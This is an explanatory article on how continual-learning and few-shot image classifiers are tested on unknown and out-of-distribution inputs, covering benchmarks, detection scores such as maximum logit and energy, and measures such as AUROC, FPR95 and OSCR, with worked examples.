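# Testing how continual and few-shot learners handle novel and out-of-distribution inputs

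## The closed-world assumption and the scoring of unknown inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class on a list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, usually trained on a large set of labelled examples and then frozen. Two branches of machine learning depart from this practice. Continual learning studies networks that take in new classes one group after another, ideally without losing the old ones. Few-shot learning studies networks that learn a class from a handful of labelled examples, sometimes only one. Although both branches study learners for a changing world, their standard tests contain no inputs from outside the classes the learner has been taught.

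Two neighbouring fields do use such inputs. In open-set recognition (OSR), a model classifies inputs from known classes and rejects inputs from unknown ones. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a model flags inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Researchers who study how continual or few-shot learners handle novelty borrow their vocabulary, detectors and measures from these fields.

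### What a closed world is

The closed-world assumption is that every test input belongs to a class the model has learned. The survey *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) writes it as an equation between the set of test classes and the set of training classes. In an open world, the training classes are only some of the test classes, and the rest are unknown. *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (Mazumder and Liu, 2022) states the assumption less formally, saying that whatever appears in testing or in use has already appeared in training. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, where the implicit assumption is that no other classes exist.

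The closed-world assumption is also built into the classifier. A network with 100 classes computes 100 numbers for an image, called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The 100 probabilities therefore add up to 1, which leaves none for "something else". A cat-and-dog network will label a fox as a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. A test without foxes doesn't measure how often this happens or how confident the wrong answers are.

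### Split CIFAR-100

CIFAR-100 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side, in 100 classes, with 500 training and 100 test images per class. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (*iCaRL*, 2016) used it to test class-incremental learning (CIL), in which a network learns groups of classes in sequence and must then classify images among all of them without being told which group an image belongs to. No agreed protocol existed, so they proposed one. They put the 100 classes in a fixed random order, split them into groups of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50, and trained on one group at a time. After each group, they measured accuracy on the test images, "considering only those classes that have already been trained".

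In the version with ten groups of ten classes, each group is called a task. After task 1, the test covers 10 classes and 1,000 images. After task 3, it covers 30 classes and 3,000 images. The other 7,000 test images, from the 70 classes still to come, could serve as unknown inputs, but the protocol excludes them until the network has been trained on their classes.

Recent papers still use this design. *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) presents Split CIFAR-100 as a standard benchmark and tests after each stage on all classes observed so far. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* (2026) uses the ten-by-ten split.

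Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, distinguish single-head testing, where the network chooses among all classes so far, from multi-head testing, where the tester reveals which task an image comes from. Suppose a network learns the ten handwritten digits in five pairs, ending with 8 and 9. Given an image of an 8, it chooses between 8 and 9 in a multi-head test and among all ten digits in a single-head test. Chaudhry and colleagues argue for single-head testing because a task label gives away part of the answer. Split CIFAR-100 is single-head, which makes it demanding, but in both kinds of test the correct class is always among the options.

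Two numbers usually sum up the results. Write a(k, j) for the accuracy on the test images of task j after the network has trained on tasks 1 to k. Average accuracy after task k is the mean over the tasks so far:

A(k) = [a(k, 1) + a(k, 2) + … + a(k, k)] / k

Forgetting compares the present accuracy on an old task with the best the network ever managed on it:

f(k, j) = (highest a(l, j) for any l before k) − a(k, j)

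Average forgetting is the mean of f(k, j) over the k − 1 earlier tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on task 1 starts at 0.7 and is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of the next three tasks. The best earlier value is 0.8, so forgetting is 0.3. Measuring from the initial 0.7 would give 0.2 and would ignore the improvement from learning the second task.

Both formulas are still used, for instance in *Natural Gradient Descent for Online Continual Learning* (2026), but their names vary. In *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse*, "average accuracy" means the average of A(1), A(2) and so on over the whole sequence, which Rebuffi and colleagues call average incremental accuracy. That figure is usually higher than A(10) because the early steps involve fewer classes, so it helps to check which average a table reports.

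These numbers are good at exposing catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. In the ten-class version of the experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues, a network that only trained on each new group ended up predicting only classes from the last one, which caps its final accuracy at 10%. Their method, iCaRL, keeps a replay buffer of up to 2,000 past images and assigns a new image to the class whose stored examples it most resembles on average. It reached an average incremental accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 44.4% for a method without a buffer. But none of these networks' scores would change if, after task 3, the network confidently gave a known label to every one of the 7,000 unused images. This is one reason for the complaint that continual learning benchmarks test too little.

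### A miniImageNet episode

Few-shot tests apply the closed-world assumption within each small test. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) made the miniImageNet dataset from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. miniImageNet has 100 classes of 600 images, each 84 by 84 pixels. They trained on 80 classes and held back 20 for testing.

The unit of testing is the episode. To build a 5-way 1-shot episode, the tester draws five of the 20 held-back classes at random, such as king crab, lion, school bus, electric guitar and vase. One labelled picture of each class forms the support set, which is all the instruction the network gets on these classes. The tester then draws more pictures of the same five classes, without labels. These are the queries, and the network has to sort them "into one of these N classes", where N is five. Guessing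 succeeds one time in five. Since 20 classes allow 15,504 different sets of five, the tester can run many episodes and average the accuracy.

Few-shot researchers call the held-back classes "novel" because the training data contains no images of them. But the support set, which the model receives before any query, contains a labelled example of every class in the episode. If a known class is one the model has learned to name by the time of the test, all five classes are known, even though they are called novel. Unknown queries would have to come from outside the episode, for example from the other 15 test classes, which hold 9,000 images and are never used in the standard episode.

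The closed world is again part of the method as well as the test. A matching network compares the query with each support picture, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and adds up the support labels according to their weights. The weights sum to 1 whatever the query shows, so if the support classes are crab, lion, bus, guitar and vase, a picture of an hourglass is still labelled as some mixture of those five. Training doesn't correct this, because Vinyals and colleagues follow the principle that "test and train conditions must match" and train on episodes in which every query has a right answer among the support classes. Their best network scored 46.6% on 5-way 1-shot episodes, against 23.0% for a direct comparison of pixels. Both figures measure accuracy in choosing among five classes when one of them is correct, and testing queries from outside those classes requires a different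 episode design.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of unknown

When a test includes unfamiliar inputs, its result depends heavily on which ones. The most basic distinction is between semantic shift and covariate shift. In semantic shift, the inputs belong to new classes, as when a model trained on cats and dogs is given an image of a fox. Covariate shift changes the form in which known classes appear. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a model that is trained on photographs of dogs and then given drawings of dogs.

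Researchers disagree on what a detector should do with the drawing. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as out-of-distribution, so the detector should reject them. Zhu and colleagues treat it as an error when a detector flags a known class only because the image comes from another domain. Mazumder and Liu leave covariate shift out of their account of novelty. Rejecting the drawing can therefore count as a success in one benchmark and a false alarm in another.

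The label "out-of-distribution" also doesn't show whether a test includes unknown classes. *Beyond Point-wise Neural Collapse* includes the Split ImageNet-R benchmark under out-of-distribution robustness. Its images are paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes. This is covariate shift, and the closed-world assumption still holds because each test image belongs to a class the network has learned.

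Unknown inputs that closely resemble the known classes are called near-OOD, and those that plainly do not are called far-OOD. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Valdenegro-Toro lists the related dataset CIFAR-100 as near-OOD and handwritten digits and textures as far-OOD. According to Zhu and colleagues, OOD detection usually takes its unknowns from an unrelated dataset, while open-set recognition divides the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. Open-set tests therefore tend to use unknowns that are closer to the known classes, and they also measure how well the model classifies the known inputs.

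A last distinction is whether the model was trained on examples of the unknown class. *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition* (Günther, Cruz and colleagues, 2017) describes an airport camera that looks for people on a watch-list. Airport staff are not on the list, but they walk past every day, so the system can be trained on pictures of them as examples of people to ignore, which makes them known unknowns. Passengers who are not on the list are unknown unknowns, because the system has no pictures of them.

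Günther and colleagues built a test from a public collection of face photographs. The 602 people with more than three pictures became the known identities. Another 1,070 people, with two or three pictures each, served as known unknowns, and one picture of each went into the training set. The 4,096 people with a single picture became unknown unknowns and appeared only in the test. One method, linear discriminant analysis, finds the directions in the data that best separate the training classes, with all the known unknowns treated as one extra class. It detected known unknowns very well but failed on unknown unknowns. Another method, the extreme value machine, estimates how likely a face is to fall within the region that a known person's pictures occupy, and it handled both groups about equally well. A detector that does well on unknowns resembling those in its training set may therefore still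 do badly on others. If a detector was trained or tuned on example unknowns, the test needs to include unknowns from a different source.

Other authors use "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" differently. Mundt and colleagues, who work on continual learning, call an input a known unknown when the model is unsure of it. Valdenegro-Toro similarly uses the term for something the model is aware of not knowing. Under these definitions, the label depends on the model's response, so the same photograph can be a known unknown for one network and an unknown unknown for another. Günther's definitions depend on the training data instead, so an experimenter can label the inputs before running anything. The terms have Günther's meaning from here on.

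### Four detection scores

A detector gives each input a score, accepts inputs that score above a threshold as known, and rejects the rest. Four scores recur throughout the literature. All are post-hoc, meaning that they use a trained network without retraining it. Authors differ on the sign, so in the formulas below a higher score always means that the input is more likely known.

The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, the probability of the class the network predicts. With z(1), z(2), … for the logits, it is

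MSP = highest value over classes c of exp(z(c)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + …]

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline score and acknowledged its weakness. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead for one class becomes a probability close to 1.

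The maximum logit skips the softmax:

MaxLogit = highest z(c)

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) moved from small images to high-resolution ones with hundreds of classes. It found that a "surprisingly simple detector" based on the maximum logit outperformed prior methods in all the large-scale tasks it considered.

The energy score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input so that it is low for familiar data. The detection score is the negative of that energy:

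−E = T × log[exp(z(1)/T) + exp(z(2)/T) + …]

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. When T = 1, the logarithm of the MSP equals the maximum logit minus the negative energy, both of which are useful quantities.

Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, so an image with logits 9, 3 and 3 gets the same confidence, 0.995, as one with logits 5, −1 and −1. Their maximum logits, however, are 9 and 5, and their negative energies are about 9.005 and 5.005. Liu and colleagues report a similar case from a network trained on CIFAR-10, in which a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

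The usual training loss alone does not fix the energy, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same amount to all the logits of an image changes the energy but not those probabilities. Liu and colleagues' argument that energy is theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that rare inputs get high energy, therefore seems too strong for an ordinary classifier. The usefulness of energy is better read as a regularity in how trained networks behave, and this regularity does appear to be real. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that known and unknown inputs often have similar average logits, but that known inputs have a higher peak and unknown inputs a flatter profile, with raised values for the classes the network did not predict. The higher peak helps both the maximum logit and the energy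 score distinguish known inputs from unknown ones. The raised values for the other classes make the energy score slightly less effective, since every logit adds to its sum.

The Mahalanobis distance leaves the logits aside and works with features, the list of numbers that a network computes for an image in one of its internal layers. Let h be the features of the input, μ(c) the average features of the training images in class c, and S the covariance matrix, which records how widely features spread around their class averages in each direction. The score is

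M = highest value over classes c of −(h − μ(c))ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ(c))

The score is the squared distance from the input to the closest class average, measured in units of the normal spread, with a minus sign in front. Suppose there are only two features, uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1, and a class average at the origin. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the origin, but the first scores −1 and the second −4, because a deviation of 2 is one standard deviation in the first direction and two in the second. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) presents the method with two further steps. The method nudges each input slightly towards its closest class before measuring, and it repeats the calculation in many layers and combines the results with learned weights. Unlike the other three scores, it needs statistics from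 the training data, which is a burden for a continual learner that no longer has most of that data.

### AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR

Comparing detectors by accuracy would require a threshold, and the four scores are on different scales. The most common measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), avoids this problem. It equals the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing.

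It is easy to work out by hand. Let four known inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unknown inputs 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. That makes 12 pairs of one known and one unknown input. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each score higher than all three unknowns, which gives six wins. The one at 0.6 is above two of them and the one at 0.4 is above one. The total is 9 wins out of 12, so AUROC is 0.75. (A tie would count as half a win.)

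AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Hendrycks and Gimpel could find an average confidence of 91% on noise and still report an AUROC of 90% for it, because real digits usually scored even higher. In their other results, AUROC varied widely with the choice of unknowns. For the same digit classifier, it was 99% against another kind of random noise and 85% against letters in printed typefaces. For a program trained on newswire text to label parts of speech, it was 80% against tweets and 61% against blog posts, which are closer to newswire in style. Resemblance as people judge it is only a rough guide, though. The digit classifier's AUROC was 96% against handwritten characters from many alphabets, so it separated them from digits more easily than it separated the first kind of noise.

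FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of known inputs pass. Lower is better. In the example, four known inputs are too few for exactly 95%, so all four have to pass, and a single low-scoring one lowers the threshold to 0.4. The unknowns at 0.7 and 0.5 then pass as well, which makes FPR95 two thirds. Practitioners can set a threshold this way because it requires only known inputs, and they usually have no representative unknown ones.

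Because FPR95 is measured at one threshold and AUROC averages over all of them, a method can do better on one and worse on the other. Liu and colleagues compared energy with softmax confidence on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unknowns. Energy had the better FPR95, 35.59% against 48.49%, but the worse AUROC, 90.96% against 91.89%. Across six unknown datasets, energy cut the average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% but raised the average AUROC by only about one point, from 90.90% to 91.88%.

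Unlike either of these measures, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) accounts for whether accepted known inputs get the right label. For each threshold, it plots the share of known inputs that both pass and receive the correct class against the share of unknown inputs that pass. The area under the curve summarizes the results. Günther and colleagues plot a similar curve for faces, with correct identifications on one axis and false alarms on the other.

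If the classifier mislabels the known input scored 0.8 in the seven-score example, AUROC stays at 0.75. In the OSCR calculation, that input's three wins over unknown inputs no longer count, which leaves 6 out of 12, an area of 0.5. At the loosest threshold, which accepts every input, the curve ends at 0.75, the ordinary closed-world accuracy. A classifier can therefore raise its OSCR by classifying known inputs more accurately, without getting better at rejecting unknown ones.

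### The share of unknowns

AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR each treat known and unknown inputs as separate pools, so the relative size of the pools does not affect their scores on average. This makes them convenient in research but potentially misleading in use, because the relative size matters a great deal to anyone who has to respond to a detector's alarms.

A detector that accepts 95% of known inputs and 50% of unknown ones has an FPR95 of 50%. On 900 known and 100 unknown inputs, it raises 45 false alarms (5% of the known inputs) and 50 correct ones (half of the unknown inputs), so about 53% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 in every 1,000 inputs are unknown, the same detector raises about 50 false alarms and 5 correct ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct.

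| Inputs | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 known, 500 unknown | 25 | 250 | 91% |
| 900 known, 100 unknown | 45 | 50 | 53% |
| 990 known, 10 unknown | 49.5 | 5 | 9% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel were aware of this and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of unknown inputs that trigger an alarm. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR roughly equal to the share of unknowns in the test. Two of their experiments had nearly the same AUROC but very different AUPRs. In one, a network trained on CIFAR-100 was tested with photographs of scenes as the unknowns, which made up 73% of the inputs. AUROC was 91% and AUPR was 96%. In the other, a classifier of news stories was tested with two left-out subjects as the unknowns, which made up 4.5% of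 the inputs. AUROC was 92% and AUPR was 56%. The news detector was still far better than guessing, but its alarms would have been much less reliable than those of the CIFAR-100 detector.

For continual learners, the share of unknown inputs also changes as they learn more tasks. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier benchmark for using as many unknown inputs as known ones, a proportion they call "inflated" for real-world use. They test on Split CIFAR-100 and treat the classes of all later tasks as unknown. With ten tasks of ten classes, 90% of the test images are unknown after the first task and 10% after the ninth. They report AUROC and FPR95 averaged over the tasks, and those averages hardly depend on the proportions. To calculate an expected number of false alarms from them, a user would have to estimate how often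 unknown inputs occur in practice.

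## Unseen ImageNet classes and the strength of the closed-set classifier

The proportion of unknown images in a test determines how many of a detector's alarms are correct, but it doesn't show how hard the unknowns are to spot. Open-set researchers first measured this difficulty by counting classes. Later experiments showed that the choice of unknown classes matters far more than their number, and that a well-trained ordinary classifier can detect unknown images about as well as methods designed for that task.

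### Open space risk and openness

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition of open-set recognition. It started from the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of examples with a plane. If the dogs in the training data lie on one side and the birds and frogs on the other, the classifier labels everything on the dogs' side a dog, even a raccoon that is far from any dog in the training data.

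Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known examples open space. The open space risk of a dog recogniser is

open space risk = (volume of open space labelled "dog") / (total volume labelled "dog")

Scheirer and colleagues measure both volumes inside a large ball around the training examples, because half of an unbounded space has infinite volume. If the classifier labels 100 units of volume as "dog" and 80 of them are far from any training example, the open space risk is 0.8. A classifier could lower this risk by accepting only near-copies of its training images, but it would then reject many real dogs. They therefore define open-set recognition as minimising the sum of open space risk and a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their method adds a second plane parallel to the first, so that "dog" covers a slab instead of half the space.

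The definition doesn't settle how far from the data open space begins, and Scheirer and colleagues present the ratio as only one theoretical possibility. It has been more useful as a way of thinking about the problem than as a number to report. Their other measure, openness, is easy to calculate:

openness = 1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)]

The target classes are those the system has to identify. Suppose it learns six classes, has to identify all six, and is tested on ten, four of which are unknown. Openness is then 1 − √(12/16), or about 13.4%. *Class Anchor Clustering* (2020) uses this version of the formula for the same split of handwritten digits.

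Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, noticed that the original formula can give negative values. With 3 target classes, 10 training classes and 15 test classes, it gives −5.4%. They replaced the number of target classes with the number of training classes, which gives 10.6% for the same case. *FSOS-AMC* (2024), on few-shot recognition of radio signals, uses this revised formula. The two versions agree whenever the system has to identify every class it was trained on, as in the six-class example.

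### Accuracy and detection

By 2021, many papers had reported large improvements over the standard baseline, an ordinary classifier scored by its maximum softmax probability. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, suspected that the baseline was undertrained. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, papers repeatedly gave the baseline's AUROC as 57.7%, a figure from networks trained for only 30 passes through the data. Vaze and colleagues trained for 100 passes, kept the same scoring rule, and got 68.9%.

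They then improved the classifier with standard techniques: 600 passes over the training data, stronger random image distortions, a better learning-rate schedule, and softened training labels. They also replaced the softmax probability with the maximum logit. Accuracy on the known classes rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and AUROC reached 83.0%. Across all the settings they tried on TinyImageNet, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of 0.93.

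| Benchmark | Known / unknown classes | Openness | AUROC, earlier baseline | AUROC, improved baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 / 4 | 13% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 / 4 | 13% | 88.6% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 / 4 | 13% | 67.7% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 / 10 | 33% | 81.6% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 / 50 | 63% | 80.5% | 96.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 / 180 | 57% | 57.7% | 83.0% |

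The improved baseline beat the best earlier method on four of the six benchmarks. Vaze and colleagues also applied the same training improvements to ARPL+CS, a leading specialised method, and its average AUROC was within 0.03 percentage points of the baseline's. Much of the reported progress in open-set recognition could therefore have come from better training of the underlying classifier.

Their best-known figure is a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy and AUROC, across three training methods and five of these benchmarks. Part of this correlation must come from differences between the benchmarks, since digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to separate from unknowns. The 0.93 correlation on TinyImageNet is better evidence, because the dataset stays the same and only the training and scoring change.

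Vaze and colleagues offer two explanations. First, they expect more accurate classifiers to be better calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. This doesn't fully explain the result, because calibration concerns inputs from known classes and puts no limit on the confidence an unknown one receives. The second explanation is based on the length of feature vectors, which they found grew much longer during training for known images than for unknown ones. This is apparently because the training loss favors long vectors for images the network classifies easily and short ones for images it classifies with low confidence. Longer vectors produce larger logits, and the softmax discards much of this information, so they preferred the maximum logit.

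*BackMix* (2025) suggests that good classifiers rely more on the object and less on the background. In its experiments, breaking the link between objects and their usual backgrounds improved detection. One method, filling the backgrounds with pieces of other unedited images, improved detection but slightly lowered accuracy, so better detection doesn't always come with higher accuracy.

The relationship also held on ImageNet, though less tightly. Vaze and colleagues took ready-made networks of several designs, all trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one easy and one hard. The correlation was 0.63 on the easy set and 0.88 on the hard one. Within the ResNet family, it was 0.99 or higher on both. The vision transformer departed from the trend, but it had an unfair advantage because its pretraining included some of the "unknown" classes. Vaze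 and colleagues also found the trend less clear at very high accuracies, perhaps because AUROC was then close to its maximum.

Results from weak classifiers fit the same pattern. In *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026), a network that identifies types of epileptic seizure from brain recordings had an accuracy of 55% to 74% on known types and an AUROC of only 64.2% with the energy score. The paper attributes the low AUROC to the moderate classifier, but confirming this would require testing a stronger one on the same recordings.

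### Which classes are unknown

The openness values in the table above are a poor guide to difficulty. Three benchmarks share an openness of 13% but differ in AUROC, and CIFAR+50 has the highest openness of the six but is easier than CIFAR-10. In CIFAR+50, the known classes are four kinds of vehicle and the unknown classes are animals. A network can tell many of the animals from the vehicles by colour or texture, without learning anything about what makes something a vehicle.

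Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to control for this. Its ImageNet part treats the usual 1,000 classes as known and draws the unknown classes from about 10,000 others in a larger version of ImageNet. ImageNet arranges its classes in a tree, where an elephant is a kind of placental mammal, which is a kind of mammal. The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them. Vaze and colleagues added up each candidate's distances to all 1,000 known classes, then chose 1,000 candidates with large totals as easy and 1,000 with small totals as hard. A candidate very close to one known class but far from most of the others could still have a large total, so some "easy" classes may be quite confusable.

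The benchmark also has three parts whose classes are all bird species, all car models or all aircraft variants. The bird images are labelled for 312 attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues calculated how often each attribute appears in each species and used these frequencies to compare species. An unknown species counts as hard if its attributes closely match those of a known one.

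Hard unknown classes lowered AUROC on every dataset. With the maximum logit, it fell from 88.3% on easy classes to 79.3% on hard ones for birds, from 90.7% to 82.3% for aircraft, and from 78.7% to 72.8% for ImageNet. (For birds and aircraft, the second figure combines medium and hard classes.) The number of unknown classes made little difference. When Vaze and colleagues increased the number of randomly drawn ImageNet unknowns from 1,000 classes to 10,000, openness rose from 18% to 59%, but AUROC fell by about 0.6 points. The easy and hard ImageNet sets differ by about six points in AUROC, although both have an openness of 18%.

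Most of this follows from how AUROC is calculated. The AUROC against a mixture of unknown classes is the average of the AUROCs for each class, weighted by the number of images in each. Suppose a detector scores 90% against half of all possible unknown classes and 70% against the other half. Random samples of 1,000 and 10,000 classes will both give about 80%. A sample from only the harder half will give about 70%, even if it has just ten classes. Adding classes changes the expected result only if the new classes are easier or harder to detect, on average, than the old ones.

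### Negative classes seen in training

The ImageNet part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark has no unknown classes for training. *Large-Scale Open-Set Classification Protocols for ImageNet* (Palechor, Bhoumik and Günther, 2022) includes some, called negative classes. The test contains new images of these known unknowns, as well as images of classes that the network has never seen.

Palechor and colleagues compared three ways of training the same kind of network. Plain training uses only the known classes. The second method adds one output, a background class, for all the negatives. The third, the entropic open-set loss, adds no output and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when given a negative image.

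The last three columns of the table give the share of known images that the network accepted and labelled correctly at the threshold where it accepted 10% of the unknown images.

| Protocol | Known classes | Negative classes | Unknown classes | Plain | Background class | Entropic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 116 dogs | 67 other four-legged animals | 166 non-animals | 54.9% | 51.9% | 66.7% |
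| P2 | 30 hunting dogs | 31 other hunting dogs | 55 other four-legged animals | 44.3% | 33.9% | 47.6% |
| P3 | 151 mixed | 97 mixed | 164 mixed | 54.0% | 54.3% | 56.8% |

On new images of the negative classes, the entropic loss and the background class both beat plain training. On unseen classes, most of that advantage disappeared. The entropic loss gained about 12 points in P1, where the unknowns are classes such as vehicles and furniture, but only about 3 in P2 and P3. Training with a background class did worse than plain training in P1 and P2. Learning to reject some classes evidently helps a model reject other classes that are plainly different from the known ones, but helps much less with classes that resemble the known ones.

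When the threshold accepts every image, the plain network classifies 67.8% of known images correctly in P1 and 77.7% in P3, but at the stricter threshold it does slightly worse in P3 than in P1. Higher accuracy on an easier set of known classes is therefore weak evidence of better detection. The link that Vaze and colleagues found between accuracy and detection concerns different classifiers tested on the same classes.

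Even with the classes held fixed, a more accurate network can score worse at the 10% threshold. In P1, Palechor and colleagues compared the plain network after 20 and after 120 passes through the data. Its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 67.8%, but its score at the 10% threshold dropped from 66.4% to 54.9%. In P2, longer training improved both figures. Since the P1 result uses softmax probabilities, the extra training may mainly have made the network overconfident.

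Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* with five ways of scoring or adjusting the trained networks, including the maximum logit. The entropic loss improved almost all of them. Most combinations still did well on negative classes and poorly on unseen ones, especially under difficult conditions. Bisgin and colleagues point out that a post-hoc method can't repair features in which known and unknown classes overlap.

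### OSR and OOD methods on the same tests

Negative classes have a counterpart in OOD detection called Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to assign equal probability to every class on a large collection of unrelated images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) compared it with other methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition.

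On small images, with the maximum logit as the score, Outlier Exposure raised average AUROC from 94.4% to 98.6% on six OOD datasets and from 90.3% to 93.6% on four open-set benchmarks. On larger images, it usually lowered AUROC. For birds, ordinary training gave 88.3% on easy unknowns and 79.3% on hard ones. Outlier Exposure lowered these to 79.2% and 73.8% with photographs of places, and to 75.2% and 70.3% with a broad collection of web images. On ImageNet, however, the photographs of places helped slightly.

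Wang and colleagues traced the difference to the choice of outliers. They found that detection was better when the training outliers were closer, in the network's features, to the unknown images in the test. For the small-image tests, a collection of 300,000 random images happened to lie close to the unknowns. Finding outliers that cover everything an ImageNet classifier might be given is much harder. This agrees with what Palechor and colleagues found for negative classes. A near-perfect score can therefore depend on a resemblance between training outliers and test unknowns that users can't count on.

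The maximum logit and energy were the most dependable post-hoc scores across datasets. Both are sensitive to the length of the feature vector. But their advantage depends on how the network was trained. When Wang and colleagues added Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.5% to 95.8%, but the maximum logit's average AUROC fell from 94.4% to 86.6% on the OOD datasets, while rising slightly on the open-set benchmarks.

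Wang and colleagues also report that accuracy and OOD detection are positively correlated on small datasets but negatively correlated on large ones. The reversal is limited evidence against the earlier finding, because the comparison involves only four training set-ups, two of them versions of Outlier Exposure. It shows that changing the training method can improve one ability while worsening the other, whereas Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet comparison mostly varied the network's design.

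### Unknowns accepted with high confidence

All these AUROCs average over easy and difficult unknowns. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) look only at unknown images that the classifier labels with at least 90% confidence, and report the share that the system accepts as known. These errors are the most likely to cause harm when people review only low-confidence cases. On birds, a classifier scored by softmax probability accepted 16.3% of all unknown images but 44.2% of the high-confidence ones. The 2019 survey *Learning and the Unknown* had already noted that "uncertain is not unknown", and that a classifier can assign high confidence to unknown inputs.

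When Chen and colleagues replaced an older image encoder, ResNet50, with the stronger DINOv2, the system accepted and correctly labelled 49.5% of known aircraft, up from 10.1%. But it also accepted 86.9% of high-confidence unknowns, up from 48.4%. This seems at first to contradict the claim that a better classifier is better at detecting unknowns.

The comparison is not quite a fair test of that claim. Both systems used default thresholds, so they may have rejected different shares of known images, and each encoder had its own set of high-confidence unknowns. Chen and colleagues also froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier on top. Their acceptance figures imply that the DINOv2 version classifies between 72% and 78% of known aircraft correctly, and its AUROC with softmax probability is 64.8%. Vaze and colleagues trained their entire aircraft network, which had an OSCR of 86.8%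 on easy unknowns and therefore an accuracy at least that high. This more accurate system was also the better detector, with an AUROC of 90.7% on easy unknowns and 82.3% on harder ones.

Chen and colleagues' remedy, EGUR-A, checks whether the predicted class has enough evidence to accept the image. It makes four measurements in the encoder's features:

- the distance to the nearest training images of the predicted class;
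- how that distance compares with the distance to the closest rival class;
- the share of neighbouring training images that belong to the predicted class;
- how much closer the image is to the average of the predicted class than to that of any other.

The weakest result determines the outcome, so a good score on one check can't make up for failure on another. EGUR-A then combines this outcome with a measure of how far the image departs from the general pattern of known features. The next table compares EGUR-A with other scores, including ViM, an earlier method that also measures such departures. Within each row, all methods reject the same share of known images.

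| Test | Known images rejected | Softmax probability | Maximum logit | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1% | 33.1% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6% | 47.2% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, hard unknowns | 23.8% | 84.7% | 44.7% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

*Share of high-confidence unknown images accepted as known (lower is better).*

EGUR-A has the lowest error in each row, but its lead over ViM is small on aircraft and ImageNet, and on those two tests it accepts slightly more unknowns overall. It also rejects many known images, including about 70% of them on aircraft. Chen and colleagues balance the two kinds of evidence with a rule that doesn't use unknown images, except that it includes a fixed correction they justify partly by results on unknown aircraft. The rule did choose the best available setting on a separate dataset of cars.

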